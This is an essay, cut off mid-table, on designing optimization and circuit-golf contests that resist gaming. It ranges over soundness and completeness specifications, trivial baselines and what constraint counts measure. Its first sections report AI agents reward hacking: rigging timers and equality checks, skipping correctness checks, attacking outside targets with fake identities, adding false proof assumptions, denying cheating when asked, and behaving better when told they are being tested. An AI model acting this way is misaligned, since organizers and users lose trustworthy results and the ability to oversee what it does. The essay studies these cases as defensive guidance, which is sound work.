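The clearest cases of blind search are old. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, for example, a learning program drove in circles collecting bonuses instead of finishing the race. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, points out that the program had no general knowledge of what the game's objects represented, so it couldn't have known it was cheating.

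AlphaEvolve, a mathematical search system from Google DeepMind, works at a much higher level but selects in the same way. A language model repeatedly rewrites a program that proposes mathematical objects, and the system keeps the changes that raise a score. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports that on 67 problems, AlphaEvolve rediscovered most of the best known constructions and improved several. The paper describes it as a tool for building objects with good quantitative properties, such as a good constant in an inequality. Its results therefore depend on the program that checks those properties.

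*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) explains why agents game scores, using a task in which the evolving program proposes the centers of circles and a fixed checker computes their radius. Nothing in the loop is specific to geometry. The system tries changes and finds which ones increase the radius, so the mathematician has to make sure the score reflects the intended mathematics.

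Suppose the task is to fit two equal circles into a square with sides of length 1. The largest possible radius is about 0.2929. If the checker forgives overlaps of up to 0.01, to allow for rounding, the best accepted radius is about 0.2950. A search that keeps whatever scores higher will drift towards that figure and report a record that no real packing can match. It needs no intention to cheat, because the tolerance is simply part of the space it searches. (The language model that writes the changes might recognize the trick, but nothing in the loop would make it stop.)

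### When the clock or the checker is wrong

Some of the most embarrassing cases involve GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. Benchmarks usually compare a kernel's output with a reference and then score its speed. In early 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with evolutionary search. The newsletter Import AI (2025) quotes the company's claim of speed-ups as high as 10 to 100 times over kernels in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. A Twitter user then examined some of the kernels and found they were bogus.

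*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, a news article, includes Sakana's correction. A memory flaw in the company's evaluation code had sometimes let the system skip the correctness check, and the system could also exploit weaknesses in the benchmark's tasks. Sakana apologized, hardened the evaluation code and promised a revised paper. The statement leaves open whether the language models recognized the exploit as cheating or the evolutionary loop just kept whatever scored well.

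A kernel that skips its work can look almost infinitely fast, so a few bogus entries can dominate an average. If 95 kernels are really 1.5 times as fast as before and five bogus ones appear to be 100 times as fast, the average speed-up is about 6.4 times.

When METR asked OpenAI's o3 model to write a fast kernel, o3 wrote code that found the correct answer the scorer had already computed and returned it. The code also disabled the step that makes the timer wait for the GPU to finish, and its comments openly described the shortcut. In another case, o3 redefined equality so that the scorer's comparison always succeeded. Lean's comparator guards against this kind of trick.

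Later work on kernel benchmarks has tried to catch such gains more systematically. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* analyzes thousands of runs by three frontier models and holds out a separate set of tasks for the real evaluation, so an improvement on the proxy measure alone appears as a gap between the two scores. The company Wafer found a kernel that read past the end of its memory and still passed a test that allowed small numerical differences. Wafer now runs each kernel repeatedly and requires bit-identical output, which catches the fault but can also reject a legitimate kernel whose rounding varies between runs.

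A proof of correctness would have closed Sakana's loophole, but it wouldn't have stopped o3 from manipulating the timer. zk.golf avoids timer manipulation by ranking entries on a proven count, though this count reflects the intended cost less closely than running time does.

### When the model knows

The best evidence that models knowingly depart from the user's intent comes from asking them. After o3 produced its plan for the kernel, METR asked whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" all ten times. But on some other tasks o3 reliably answered that its exploit was what the user wanted, so a model can exploit a score with or without recognizing that this departs from the user's intent. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) relays a similarly ambiguous result from another benchmark, where the model's written reasoning included an explicit rationale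 in 72% of hacking episodes and often presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

Models also don't always admit to cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five frontier models on cyber tasks and found that all five cheated, but only a minority admitted it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). A model that denies cheating may be lying or may not see the exploit as cheating, and its denial is useless to an organizer either way.

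o3 cheated far more often on some tasks than on others. METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, but more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task it happened in every run. METR's leading explanation is that o3 could read the entire scoring function on RE-Bench, which made the function easier to bypass and may have given o3 the idea. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder. People who attempted METR's tasks had a financial incentive to score well, and METR knows of only one who cheated in a comparable way, although a few started their clocks late.

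Difficulty matters in Gui's results too, and an impossible task is the extreme case. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered coding tasks so that models could pass the tests only by cheating. Frontier models cheated frequently, and stronger models generally cheated more. Other studies disagree about the effect of capability. Rogero lists one that found less hacking among more capable models and another in which the trend held except for OpenAI's GPT models.

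A contest can accidentally give agents an impossible task, as ImpossibleBench does deliberately. No honest circuit for y = x³ + x + 5 has only one constraint, so an agent told to beat the two-constraint version can only fail or cheat. As records approach the true optimum, more agents will be in this position, and it may be that nobody knows the optimum has been reached.

### Legal entries that nobody foresaw

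In the earlier example where only x counted, the design with x = 10 was a valid entry, and submitting it would have deceived nobody. Entries like this break no rule that an auditor could cite, so the rates above don't include them.

Auditors found some cases hard to classify. On one METR task, models were allowed only a small set of operations but often used forbidden ones. METR couldn't tell whether they were cheating or had forgotten the instruction, and left the task out of its count. Gui considers it honest for a model to reproduce a fix it remembers from its training data. That seems right for a coding test, but an organizer hoping for new circuit techniques would be disappointed if the winning entry came from a model's memory of an existing library, and would have no grounds to disqualify it.

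The line is even harder to draw when the score is a running time. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a speed task with a flawed grader. The model did an unusual amount of work outside the function the grader timed, and tuned its code to the evaluation's test cases. peralice calls this cheating. But programmers routinely prepare data in advance or tune for expected inputs, and a contest that allowed both would have to accept the entry. Entrants in ECDSA.Fail who searched for favorable test inputs raise a similar question.

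If the rules allow an entry of this kind, the organizer can only correct the specification or the score for the next round.

### What changes the rates

Several studies ran the same tasks with and without an extra instruction or statement, and instructions sometimes helped a great deal. Two sets of results come from sources not yet described. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes AISI's tests in simulated cyber challenges, where the model could attack outside targets over what looked like an accidental internet connection. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives rates on impossible tasks.

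| Model and task | Added to the prompt | Rate without | Rate with | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 models, cyber challenges | List of banned actions and threat of automatic failure | 33.0% | 8.5% | Kouremetis |
| GPT-6 Astra, simulated cyber challenges | Explicit ban on internet access | 12.0% | 0.4% | OpenAI |
| Mythos Preview, impossible coding | Instruction not to hack | 37.5% | 20.0% | *Reward Hacking* |
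| Opus 4.6, impossible desktop tasks | Instruction not to hack | 24.0% | 31.6% | *Reward Hacking* |
| o3, optimization task | "Please do not cheat" | 80% | 80% | Rogero |
| Fable 5.2, planted shortcut | Statement that the benchmark measures behavior | 34% | 7% | peralice |
| Fable 5.1, planted shortcut | The same statement | 57% | 53% | peralice |

The largest proportional fall in gaming came from adding an explicit ban on attacking outside targets where there had been no rule. Without the ban, GPT-6 Astra went as far as creating fake identities to get malicious code accepted by simulated open-source projects, so it can hardly have thought the organizers would approve. With the ban, it attacked outside targets in only 2 of 500 runs. General appeals to honesty did less. When METR asked o3 to use only methods the task's designer likely intended, its rate of gaming the score rose from 80% to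 95%, but that is only three more runs out of twenty and may be chance.

Instructions can also redirect cheating. Under Kouremetis's strictest prompt, eight models still cheated to pass, and four cheated more than before. The cheating shifted from web searches to probing the evaluation's infrastructure.

Training may matter more than wording. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on tests they had been given. OpenAI then built an evaluation from very hard cyber problems and planted an easier route to the flag in a system that the agent had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that system in 55.4% of runs. GPT-6 Astra, whose training had penalized cheating on other tasks, never did, and it solved 1.3% of the problems honestly. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, December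 2026) reports that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

Some of this improvement may appear only when models are being tested. Fable 5.2's rate fell by four-fifths when it was told in a single line that the benchmark measured behavior, while Fable 5.1 barely reacted. peralice, who did the work in a couple of days and calls it tentative, also caught Fable 5.2 misstating the numbers its own solutions used. AISI could not tell how much Astra's suspicion that its environment was simulated affected its behavior. A model's good record on cheating benchmarks is therefore not a reason for an organizer to relax the checks, since a contest offers a prize for a low score and may not look like a test of behavior.

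Fewer exploits succeed under stricter checks, but the checks prompt new ones. Rogero describes agents that looked for other commands after their developers blocked some routes to GitHub. Rogero also reports METR's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. Exploits can also spread between agents. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) studies how this happens among coding agents, and agents in Parameter Golf copied invalid entries.

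METR recommends repairing the scorer when someone finds an exploit, because punishing a model for the hacks that a monitor catches can teach it subtler ones. Contest organizers, who can't retrain the entrants' models, can look for exploits in the scorer before the contest opens. Anthropic's experience suggests using the strongest models available for this. Some of its desktop tasks had rewarded Mythos 5.1 for guessing passwords, and the model then hacked about 15% of the time on new desktop tasks. Anthropic had tested its environments for such flaws, but with older models that couldn't find them. When it audited the environments again, about half either rewarded hacking or made it possible. It also found that weaker models can uncover more of these flaws if they get much more computing time and prompts written for the purpose.

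## Defining a valid entry so that empty and impossible circuits lose

An organizer looking for exploits can start with the definition of a valid entry. If it is too loose, an entrant can win without cheating or tampering with the scorer. Two absurd circuits, one that no prover can satisfy and one that accepts everything, show why zk.golf requires proofs of both soundness and completeness.

### The impossible circuit and the empty one

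The input is x, and the values the prover gives to the circuit's new variables are w. The output, out(x, w), is a linear combination of all the variables. An input is allowed if it meets the stated assumptions.

```
Soundness:     for every allowed x and every w, if (x, w) satisfies
               the constraints, out(x, w) meets the specification for x

Completeness:  for every allowed x, there is a w such that (x, w)
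               satisfies the constraints
```

Take the cubic again, y = x³ + x + 5, where the better of the two honest circuits scored 4. Suppose the contest required only soundness. An entrant could submit a circuit with no new variables, a constant output of 0, and one constraint:

```
1 · 1 = 0
```

No assignment satisfies this constraint. Soundness concerns only assignments that do, so the circuit is sound, with a score of 1. No sound circuit can score lower. A score of 0 means no new variables and no constraints, so the output would have to be a + bx for some constants a and b. But x³ + x + 5 − (a + bx) is a cubic with at most three roots, so a + bx can't equal x³ + x + 5 everywhere in a field as large as BN254's. Dell'Immagine and Hall-Andersen point out that the impossible circuit is sound for any specification, because a prover can't convince the verifier of anything, including false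 statements.

If the contest required only completeness, an entrant could delete the constraint and keep the output of 0. Every assignment satisfies an empty list of constraints, so the circuit would be complete, but it would also accept the false claim that 3³ + 3 + 5 = 0. Its score would be 0, the lowest possible.

Requiring both completeness and soundness rules out the empty and impossible circuits. If a circuit has both properties, then for any allowed x, some w satisfies the constraints, and every such w gives an output that meets the specification. The circuit therefore accepts a correct answer for every allowed input and never accepts a wrong one. For x = 3, the impossible circuit accepts no answer, so it isn't complete, and the empty one accepts 0 instead of 35, so it isn't sound.

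Most real bugs resemble the earlier cubic circuit with a missing constraint, which accepts wrong answers as well as the right one. ZEBRA, the tool in *Efficient Branch-and-Bound Testing and Verification of zkVMs* (2026), finds such bugs by producing several assignments that all satisfy the constraints. A soundness proof rules out these bugs without a search.

Clean's definition of completeness is slightly stricter than the one above. Veridise's *ZK Circuit Equivalence Checking* explains that developers write every circuit twice, once as a recipe for computing the variables and once as constraints, and that the proof system checks only the constraints. In Clean, the completeness proof has to show that the values computed by the circuit's own recipe satisfy the constraints.

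Verification projects often skip completeness. In *Comparison of formal verification frameworks for arithmetic circuits*, Hirai (2025) found a Lean theorem that if the constraints of an addition circuit in Succinct's virtual machine hold, then the result is correct, but he could not find a theorem for the converse. Putting soundness first makes sense for a system in use. Forged proofs could inflate a currency, as *ZKP Security Tools and Verification* (2026) notes, whereas users would soon notice a circuit that rejected every honest proof. But a contest entry may have no users to notice this. Dell'Immagine and Hall-Andersen write that Clean had completeness proofs from its early days, and that they realized only later that these proofs were what let them accept circuits from untrusted entrants.

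An impossible circuit can also be much harder to spot than 1 · 1 = 0. *Clean* (Mitscha-Baude, 2026) gives an example in a system of the kind used for zkVMs, virtual machines that prove they ran an ordinary program correctly. Such a system consists of many tables that exchange messages over channels, and every message a table takes from a channel must match one that some table sent. A table that takes a message may assume the channel's guarantee about it, such as "this number is below 256", while a table that sends one must prove the guarantee. The example defines a channel whose guarantee is "false" and a table that takes a message from it. Lean accepts soundness proofs for the table and then for the whole system. But the system can never run, because a table would have to prove "false" to send on that channel. Looking for a contradictory constraint would not reveal the problem, because there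 isn't one. In June 2026, Clean could not yet derive completeness for a whole system from the completeness of its tables, so the organizer of a zkVM contest would have needed at least to watch each entry complete some honest runs.

### What both proofs leave open

With both proofs in hand, an organizer knows that a circuit meets its specification on every allowed input. The specification may still be too weak. Suppose the organizer wants the quotient q and remainder r of a 16-bit number a on division by 10:

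| Specification | Cheapest entry | Score |
|---|---|---|
| a = 10q + r | q = 0, r = a | 0 |
| a = 10q + r, and r < 10 | q = a/10 in the field, r = 0 | 0 |
| As whole numbers, q is a/10 rounded down and r is what remains | Has to do the division | Above 0 |

The obvious mistake is to forget that r must be below 10, which allows a zero-cost entry. Adding the condition still allows one, because division in a finite field never leaves a remainder. Every a has a field element q with 10q = a, and the circuit can compute q by multiplying a by the constant 1/10, which adds nothing to the circuit's cost. For a = 7, it outputs a remainder of 0 and a 77-digit quotient. Both zero-cost entries are sound and complete.

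The third specification works because it states the answer directly, in ordinary whole numbers. zkSecurity's adder does the same by setting the output equal to the sum modulo 256. Dell'Immagine and Hall-Andersen concede that specifications can have bugs, but argue that they are much easier to review than circuits because they can be written in the most natural form and don't have to be efficient.

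If a task has only one right answer, the organizer can also prove in Lean that the specification permits only one output for each input. Neither of the first two specifications would pass this check, because for a = 7 both allow r = 7 with q = 0 as well as r = 0 with the 77-digit quotient.

That check doesn't catch a specification with a unique but wrong answer. Ochoa (2026), in *Verifying Poseidon in Clean*, proved both properties for a model of a widely used circuit for the hash function Poseidon. The original circuit rearranges the function's rounds to save constraints, and the proof shows that the model computes this rearranged version. Ochoa tested the rearranged version against the textbook one but did not prove them equal, and he wrote the model by hand from the original source code. He states both gaps openly, and an auditor can inspect them far more easily than the circuit's 402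 witness variables. For a contest, it seems better to specify the textbook function and leave entrants to prove that their shortcuts compute it. That makes the proofs longer, but AI agents can write long proofs cheaply. (Even a correct specification can cover too little, as in ECDSA.Fail, whose task is not the full algorithm.)

Assumptions can hide a missing check. Suppose a payment circuit must pick amount a if s is 0 and amount b if s is 1. One new variable and one constraint are enough:

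```
s · (b − a) = out − a
```

The circuit scores 2, and both proofs succeed by assuming that s is 0 or 1. But if nothing else in the system checks s, a cheating prover who should choose between 10 and 20 can set s to 99 and get 1,000.

Adding the constraint s · (s − 1) = 0 repairs the circuit but raises its score to 3. As long as the interface lets entrants assume that s is a bit, every serious entrant will delete the constraint because it gains them nothing. Dropping the assumption isn't enough, because completeness would then require the circuit to accept s = 99. An organizer who wants the circuit to check s has to require soundness for every s, with "s is 0 or 1" as part of the specification, but completeness only when s is a bit.

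Leaving the check to the caller is fine if the caller does it. In Clean, the proof of a larger circuit must establish a smaller circuit's assumptions before using the smaller circuit's guarantee. Mitscha-Baude's channels extend this to whole systems. The final theorem doesn't include the tables' assumptions about each other's messages, so auditors need to read only the assumptions about the system's public inputs. But a developer who copies a winning circuit into a project outside Lean doesn't get these checks, so the organizer should publish the assumptions with the circuit.

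Entrants must not be able to write their own assumptions. When Hirai asked the coding agent Claude Code to verify a weighted-sum circuit in Clean, it left one of the variables unconstrained and couldn't prove soundness. It then added an assumption that the result was the intended value instead of fixing the circuit. Comparator would reject a statement altered in this way if the organizer had fixed the assumptions in the challenge file.

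An organizer can make a similar mistake. If one assumption requires x to be below 256 and a later one requires x to be above 300, no input is allowed. Both properties then hold for every circuit, so the empty circuit wins. The organizer can rule this out with a one-line proof that a specific input meets all the assumptions.

Inputs just outside the domain are another source of trouble. To divide a by b in the field when b is not 0, an entrant needs one new variable and one constraint, q · b = a, for a score of 2. If a caller passes b = 0 and a = 0, the constraint accepts every q, as the empty circuit would. If b = 0 and a = 5, it accepts none, as with the impossible circuit. An organizer who expects zeros in practice should include them in the domain and specify a result, say q = 0. A straightforward circuit for the wider task is

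```
b · z = e
(1 − e) · b = 0
(1 − e) · z = 0
a · z = q
```

Here e is 1 unless b is 0, and z is the inverse of b, or 0 if b has none. The circuit has three new variables and four constraints, so it scores 7. This one decision about an edge case more than triples the score, so the organizer should make it before anyone starts optimizing.

Finally, neither proof limits how long the honest prover needs to find the witness. Hirai compared seven verification efforts, including Clean. All of them addressed whether solutions exist, and none seemed to state that the prover can find one in polynomial time. Suppose the task is to output a square root r of an input x that has one. A circuit can do this with one new variable and the constraint r · r = x. One entrant might compute r with a standard algorithm in under a millisecond. Another might try 0, 1, 2 and so on until something works, which would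 take around 10⁵⁹ years on average over BN254 at a billion attempts per second. Both circuits are sound and complete, and both get a score of 2.

The organizer has to run the recipes to see the difference. By November 2026, zkSecurity had moved Clean's recipes into an intermediate form meant for generating fast witness code. This should make a limit on witness-generation time practical to enforce.

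### Telling a clever saving from a degenerate entry

Some entries that look like cheating are exactly what the organizer hoped for. Suppose a circuit has to check that two bytes, a and b, equal two others, c and d. The obvious version uses two constraints, a = c and b = d. An entrant can pack each pair into one field element and use a single constraint:

```
(a + 256·b) · 1 = c + 256·d
```

If all four numbers are below 256, a + 256b = c + 256d only when a = c and b = d, just as two two-digit numbers are equal only when both digits match. A BN254 field element has room for 31 bytes, so one constraint can replace 31. The size limits are necessary because a = 256 and b = 0 give the same total as c = 0 and d = 1. An entrant who can't rely on those limits won't be able to prove soundness without adding constraints for range checks, so the proof requirement already prevents misuse of this trick.

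A workable test is whether the circuit's intended users could replace a slow, obvious version with it and lose nothing they need. The packed comparison passes this test. The square-root circuit that tries every number fails because it would never finish producing a proof, and the zero-cost remainder circuits would fail within the first few inputs tried.

Another warning sign is an entry that still works after someone changes the task. The impossible circuit is sound for every specification, and the entry with q = 0 and r = a meets the weak specification for division by 7 as well as by 10. The packed comparison, by contrast, fails once the values can exceed 255. This is only a warning sign, because a good general technique can also survive a change of task.

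How strange an entry looks is a poor guide to whether it is valid. VerifyThis' *Challenges*, the rules of a contest in program verification, requires all techniques to be general-purpose. That would be the wrong rule for circuit golf, where entrants are supposed to exploit the peculiarities of one function. VerifyThis also allows its judges to disqualify entrants for unfair behavior and to change the rules to prevent future abuse. These powers are sensible to keep in reserve, but using them against an entry that followed the written rules will cause an argument, and not using them can be worse.

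### The Q-Day Prize

Contests without a proof of correctness need an experimental version of the same tests. The simplest is a trivial baseline, which means replacing the part of an entry that is supposed to do the work with something that can't, such as an empty program or random numbers, and checking whether the result gets worse. The Q-Day Prize is an expensive example of a contest that lacked this baseline.

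Project Eleven, which sells tools for moving to quantum-resistant cryptography, offered one bitcoin to whoever broke the largest elliptic-curve key on a quantum computer. Entrants had to use Shor's algorithm, which could break this kind of cryptography on a large enough machine. The Quantum Insider's *Quantum Contest Offers 1 Bitcoin for Cracking Encryption With Shor’s Algorithm* (2025) quotes the rules as "No classical shortcuts. No hybrid tricks." The company prepared test keys of 1 to 25 bits, whereas a real Bitcoin key has 256. On 24 April 2026, Project Eleven (2026) announced that Giancarlo Lelli had won by recovering a 15-bit key, and called this a 512-fold jump from the previous public demonstration, on a 6-bit key.

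Nobody disputed that the key was correct, but a quantum program of this kind produces candidate answers, which an ordinary computer then checks against the public key. According to Protos' *Project Eleven paid a quantum prize for a random number generator*, the researcher Yuval Adam replaced the quantum computer in Lelli's code with Linux's random number generator, and the program still recovered the key in about as many attempts. The Bitcoin developer Jonas Schnelli said he had reproduced the result in about 20 lines of Python. Lelli acknowledged in the documentation that random noise could recover a key with high probability if the program took enough measurements.

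The arithmetic is simple. If each measurement amounts to one random guess among N possible keys, then k measurements find the key with probability

```
1 − (1 − 1/N)^k
```

A 15-bit key has N = 32,767. 20,000 random guesses would find the key 46% of the time, and 100,000 would find it 95% of the time. For a 256-bit key, the chance of success with 100,000 guesses is about 1 in 10⁷².

Craig Gidney, a quantum computing researcher at Google, had warned the organizers about this a year earlier, when they invited him to enter. He told them that luck would far outweigh any real contribution from the hardware (Gidney, 2026, *The predictable failure of the QDay Prize*). The organizers already knew of the problem, because their invitation promised to exclude tricks like the one in his joke paper, which "factored" every number up to 255 on a quantum computer and worked just as quickly with random numbers.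 Gidney looked over Lelli's circuit and thought it was well constructed, which made the error easier to miss. He writes that good experimentalists also "check that it breaks when it should break".

The organizers replied that three independent physicists had judged the entries against a rubric set in advance, and that Lelli's work had followed the rules. They also argued that the work was still progress because it demonstrated this type of attack on real, publicly available hardware. Gidney answered that rules that allowed this entry were badly written, and that the program would have given the same result in 1996, when quantum computers barely existed.

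The organizers' first point is a fair defence of Lelli, who disclosed the weakness, but it does not defend the contest. Their second point is hard to maintain if random numbers perform equally well. The organizers now seem to agree. Bitcoinist's *Bitcoin Quantum Alarm Backfires After Google Researcher Challenges Prize* reports that the company's chief executive, Alex Pruden, called small problems like this "a very imperfect yardstick for Q-Day" and asked for better ways to reward open benchmarking. By 26 April, Gidney had written that the organizers had accepted his criticism.

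A baseline in the rules would have prevented the dispute. For example, the organizers could have allowed only 100 measurements per key. Random guessing would then recover a 15-bit key about 0.3% of the time, so a success, especially a repeated one, would have been real evidence that the quantum computer was contributing. Perhaps nobody would have won under this rule, and it wouldn't have answered Gidney's other objection, that the contest measured something irrelevant. Quantum computers made about one error per thousand operations. A serious attack needs billions of operations and therefore error correction, which requires quite different resources.

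### What to do before opening a contest

1. Write the specification as the slowest, plainest description of the right answer, with no optimizations in it. List the assumptions separately, name who checks each one, and decide what should happen at zero, at the largest value and on empty input. Prove that at least one input is allowed and, where it should be true, that each input has only one correct output.

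2. Submit the cheapest absurd entries to the real judge. For a circuit contest, these include the impossible circuit, the empty circuit, one that returns a constant, one that copies its input to its output, and a correct circuit whose recipe searches for the witness by brute force. All of them should fail. A dull but honest circuit should pass, because a judge that rejects everything would also have rejected the absurd ones.

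3. Run an empty or random baseline wherever the judge relies on tests or measurements, with the same number of attempts that entrants get. Publish its score on the leaderboard, and require winners to beat it by more than luck would explain.

4. Give the specification to someone who didn't write it. One good exercise is for that person to write an ordinary program from the English description alone, then compare its answers with the formal specification on random inputs and edge cases.

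Outside review can itself be a contest. Paradigm's *About the Spec Hunt Challenge* describes one built around a Lean model of how contracts written in the language Solidity behave. Entrants look for a contract and a call to it for which the model gives a different result from the real compiler and Ethereum's virtual machine. Paradigm's software runs both and compares the returned data, errors, events and stored values exactly, rather than relying on the entrant's account. Each new, confirmed discrepancy earns a point and leads to a fix. Later submissions run against the corrected model, so nobody can score twice with the same defect in a different form. The comparison leaves out gas and inline assembly, among other things, so it can't find mistakes there. A circuit organizer could run a similar hunt by comparing the Lean specification of a hash function with an established software library.

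## What constraint count measures and what it leaves out

A good specification excludes useless circuits from a contest, but the organizer still has to rank the useful ones. Circuit contests usually do this by counting constraints, and zk.golf also counts allocations. The count is normally meant to approximate the time it takes to produce a proof. How well it does so depends on what the prover does with each constraint, which varies a great deal between proof systems.

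Timing the prover directly is noisier than counting constraints. *ShadowPath* (2026), which describes a private way to check whether an issuer has revoked a digital credential, reports 30 timings of one circuit with 86,034 constraints. The median was 2.207 seconds, and the middle half of the timings spread over 78 milliseconds, or about 3.5% of the median. A contest that timed each entry once couldn't reliably reward a 1% reduction in proving time, whereas a constraint count would show the removal of even one of the 86,034 constraints.

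A count is also the same on every computer, anyone can recompute it years later, and entrants can prove it in Lean. A timing depends on many things unrelated to the circuit. *Optimizing Cryptography with AI* (Gurkan, 2026) describes using AI to speed up a polynomial commitment, the component that accounts for most of the computation in many modern proof systems. Better use of the processor's cache, vector instructions and graphics hardware made it more than ten times faster than the original implementation, with the same output. In a contest ranked by time, a programmer with these skills could beat someone with a much better circuit.

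### What the prover does in four proof systems

An R1CS consists of three large matrices, one for each of the three linear combinations in a constraint. Each matrix has a row for every constraint and a column for every variable, and almost all the entries are zero. The constraint x · x = v₁, for example, has one nonzero entry in each matrix. A constraint that multiplies a sum of 500 variables by another variable has 502 nonzero entries, but it still counts as one constraint.

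The count works best for the Groth16 proof system. *On the Size of Pairing-based Non-interactive Arguments* (Groth, 2016) describes a prover that starts from the witness and evaluates the three linear combinations in every constraint, using each nonzero coefficient once. The prover then treats the results as values of polynomials and computes another polynomial from them using fast Fourier transforms (FFTs), which quickly convert between a polynomial's values and its coefficients. For n constraints, this step takes on the order of n log n multiplications.

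Finally, the prover does a long series of exponentiations, each of which combines a point on an elliptic curve with itself an enormous number of times. With m variables and n constraints, it needs about m + 3n exponentiations in a group called G1 and n in a group called G2. Gabizon, Williamson and Ciobotaru (2019), in *PLONK*, treat one exponentiation in G2 as equivalent to three in G1, which gives a total of

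```
6n + m
```

The formula gives a constraint about six times the weight of a variable. Nonzero entries don't appear in it because Groth16 needs a separate setup for each circuit, which builds the matrices into the prover's key in advance.

Groth cautions that for large statements, the FFTs may take longer than the exponentiations. He also assumes that each multiplication involves only a constant number of variables, because otherwise evaluating the constraints could take more computation than the rest of the proof.

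*Marlin* (Chiesa, Hu and colleagues, 2019) presents a system in which one setup serves many circuits. The key no longer contains a particular circuit's matrices, so each proof must also establish that the prover used the right ones, which takes work proportional to the number of nonzero entries. Gabizon and colleagues point out that Marlin's basic measure of size is the number of nonzero entries in whichever of the three matrices has the most.

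Spartan's proving time scales similarly, for a similar reason. Setty's *Spartan* defines the size of an R1CS by its nonzero entries and gives versions of the system whose prover takes time proportional to that size. The prover commits to the witness, then uses the sum-check protocol to reduce all the constraints to a claim about the three matrices at one random point. According to alinush's blog post *The Spartan zkSNARK framework*, the method for proving this claim mostly determines how much work proving takes.

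Plonk-type systems limit how many terms a constraint can sum. In the basic version, each gate has two inputs and one output, and the prover needs about nine exponentiations per gate, whether the gate multiplies or adds. An addition that adds nothing to a constraint count therefore takes as much work as a multiplication in Plonk. Many versions also offer more complex gates and lookup tables, which add work of their own.

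### A thousand running sums

Suppose a circuit has to keep a running total of 1,000 numbers and multiply each total by another number. The inputs are x₁ to x₁₀₀₀ and y₁ to y₁₀₀₀, the starting total s₀ is 0, and the outputs are w₁ to w₁₀₀₀. Written plainly, each step takes two constraints:

```
(s_(i−1) + x_i) · 1 = s_i
s_i · y_i = w_i
```

This gives 2,000 constraints and 2,000 allocations. Each addition has four nonzero entries, except the first, which has three because s₀ is 0. Each multiplication has three, so there are 6,999 nonzero entries in total.

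An entrant can remove every s by substituting the sums into the multiplications:

```
(x_1 + x_2 + … + x_i) · y_i = w_i
```

This move, which is ordinary in circuit golf, leaves 1,000 constraints and 1,000 allocations and halves the score. But the last constraint alone adds up 1,000 variables, and the circuit now has 502,500 nonzero entries, about 72 times as many as before.

The table also includes a compromise that stores only every tenth total and substitutes for the totals in between. The table assumes that all inputs are private and that a translator to Plonk turns each sum into two-input additions without looking for repetition.

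| | Plain | Every tenth total stored | All totals substituted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints | 2,000 | 1,100 | 1,000 |
| Allocations | 2,000 | 1,100 | 1,000 |
| Score | 4,000 | 2,200 | 2,000 |
| Nonzero entries | 6,999 | 8,790 | 502,500 |
| Exponentiations in Groth16, 6n + m | 16,000 | 9,700 | 9,000 |
| Entries in the fullest matrix (Marlin, Spartan) | 2,999 | 6,590 | 500,500 |
| Gates in Plonk | 1,999 | 6,490 | 500,500 |

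In Groth16, full substitution cuts the exponentiations by 44%, so the lower score reflects a real saving. The prover does 7,000 fewer exponentiations but processes 495,501 more nonzero entries, or about 71 for each exponentiation saved. The saving outweighs the added work because an exponentiation takes hundreds of field multiplications, even when the prover computes many in bulk. But the number of entries grows with the square of the number of steps. At a million steps, the substituted circuit has half a trillion entries, and each exponentiation saved adds about 71,000 of them. Substitution then adds far more work than it saves, which is the reason behind Groth's assumption.

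In Marlin, the substitution is harmful even at 1,000 steps, since the fullest matrix has 167 times as many entries. The same is generally true in Spartan, but alinush notes that when a circuit is repetitive enough, the verifier can do Spartan's most computation-heavy step itself. The substituted sums form a triangle of ones, which is regular enough for this, but irregular sums substituted throughout a hash function probably would not be.

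In Plonk, the number of gates depends on the translator. A literal translator produces about 250 times as many gates as the plain circuit, which has 1,999. A translator that detects that each sum extends the previous one restores the running totals and produces the same 1,999 gates, so the entrant's work saves nothing.

The compromise in the middle column looks like the best choice for most Groth16 users. It gets 90% of the saving in exponentiations with only 26% more nonzero entries than the plain circuit. It would still lose the contest to full substitution, which lowers the score by another 9% but has 57 times as many entries.

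The prover also has to store those entries. On BN254, an uncompressed element of G1 takes 64 bytes and one of G2 takes 128, so substitution shrinks the key from about 770 KB to 450 KB by Groth's formula for key size. If each matrix entry takes 40 bytes (32 for the coefficient and 8 for its position), the matrices grow from 0.3 MB to 20 MB. A server has enough memory for that, but the same substitution in a circuit with a million constraints could exhaust a phone's memory.

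The substituted circuit is also harder to read. Dell'Immagine and Hall-Andersen would not consider this much of a loss, since they believe that "no one should even look at constraints ever again". That is reasonable while the circuit stays in Clean, where a proof covers it. But anyone moving a winning circuit to Plonk has to work out where the long sums came from in order to undo them.

An organizer could count nonzero entries, which is as exact as counting constraints, or cap the number of terms in each linear combination. A cap of 11 terms would rule out the fully substituted circuit but allow the compromise.

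### How well the count predicts proving time

Several projects treat the number of constraints as a direct measure of Groth16 proving time. *SNARKChain* (2025) proposes a blockchain whose participants compete to produce useful proofs. To calibrate how often blocks appear, it relies on proving time growing roughly linearly with the number of constraints. *zkSAS* (2026), which uses proofs to manage access to radio spectrum, states that Groth16's proving time depends mainly on the number of constraints.

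Published measurements mostly support this. The table lists average times for four circuits from *Benchmarking ZK-Friendly Hash Functions and SNARK Proving Systems for EVM-compatible Blockchains* (2024), followed by two circuits that *ShadowPath* timed on a desktop computer.

| Circuit | Constraints | Groth16 proving time | Time per constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
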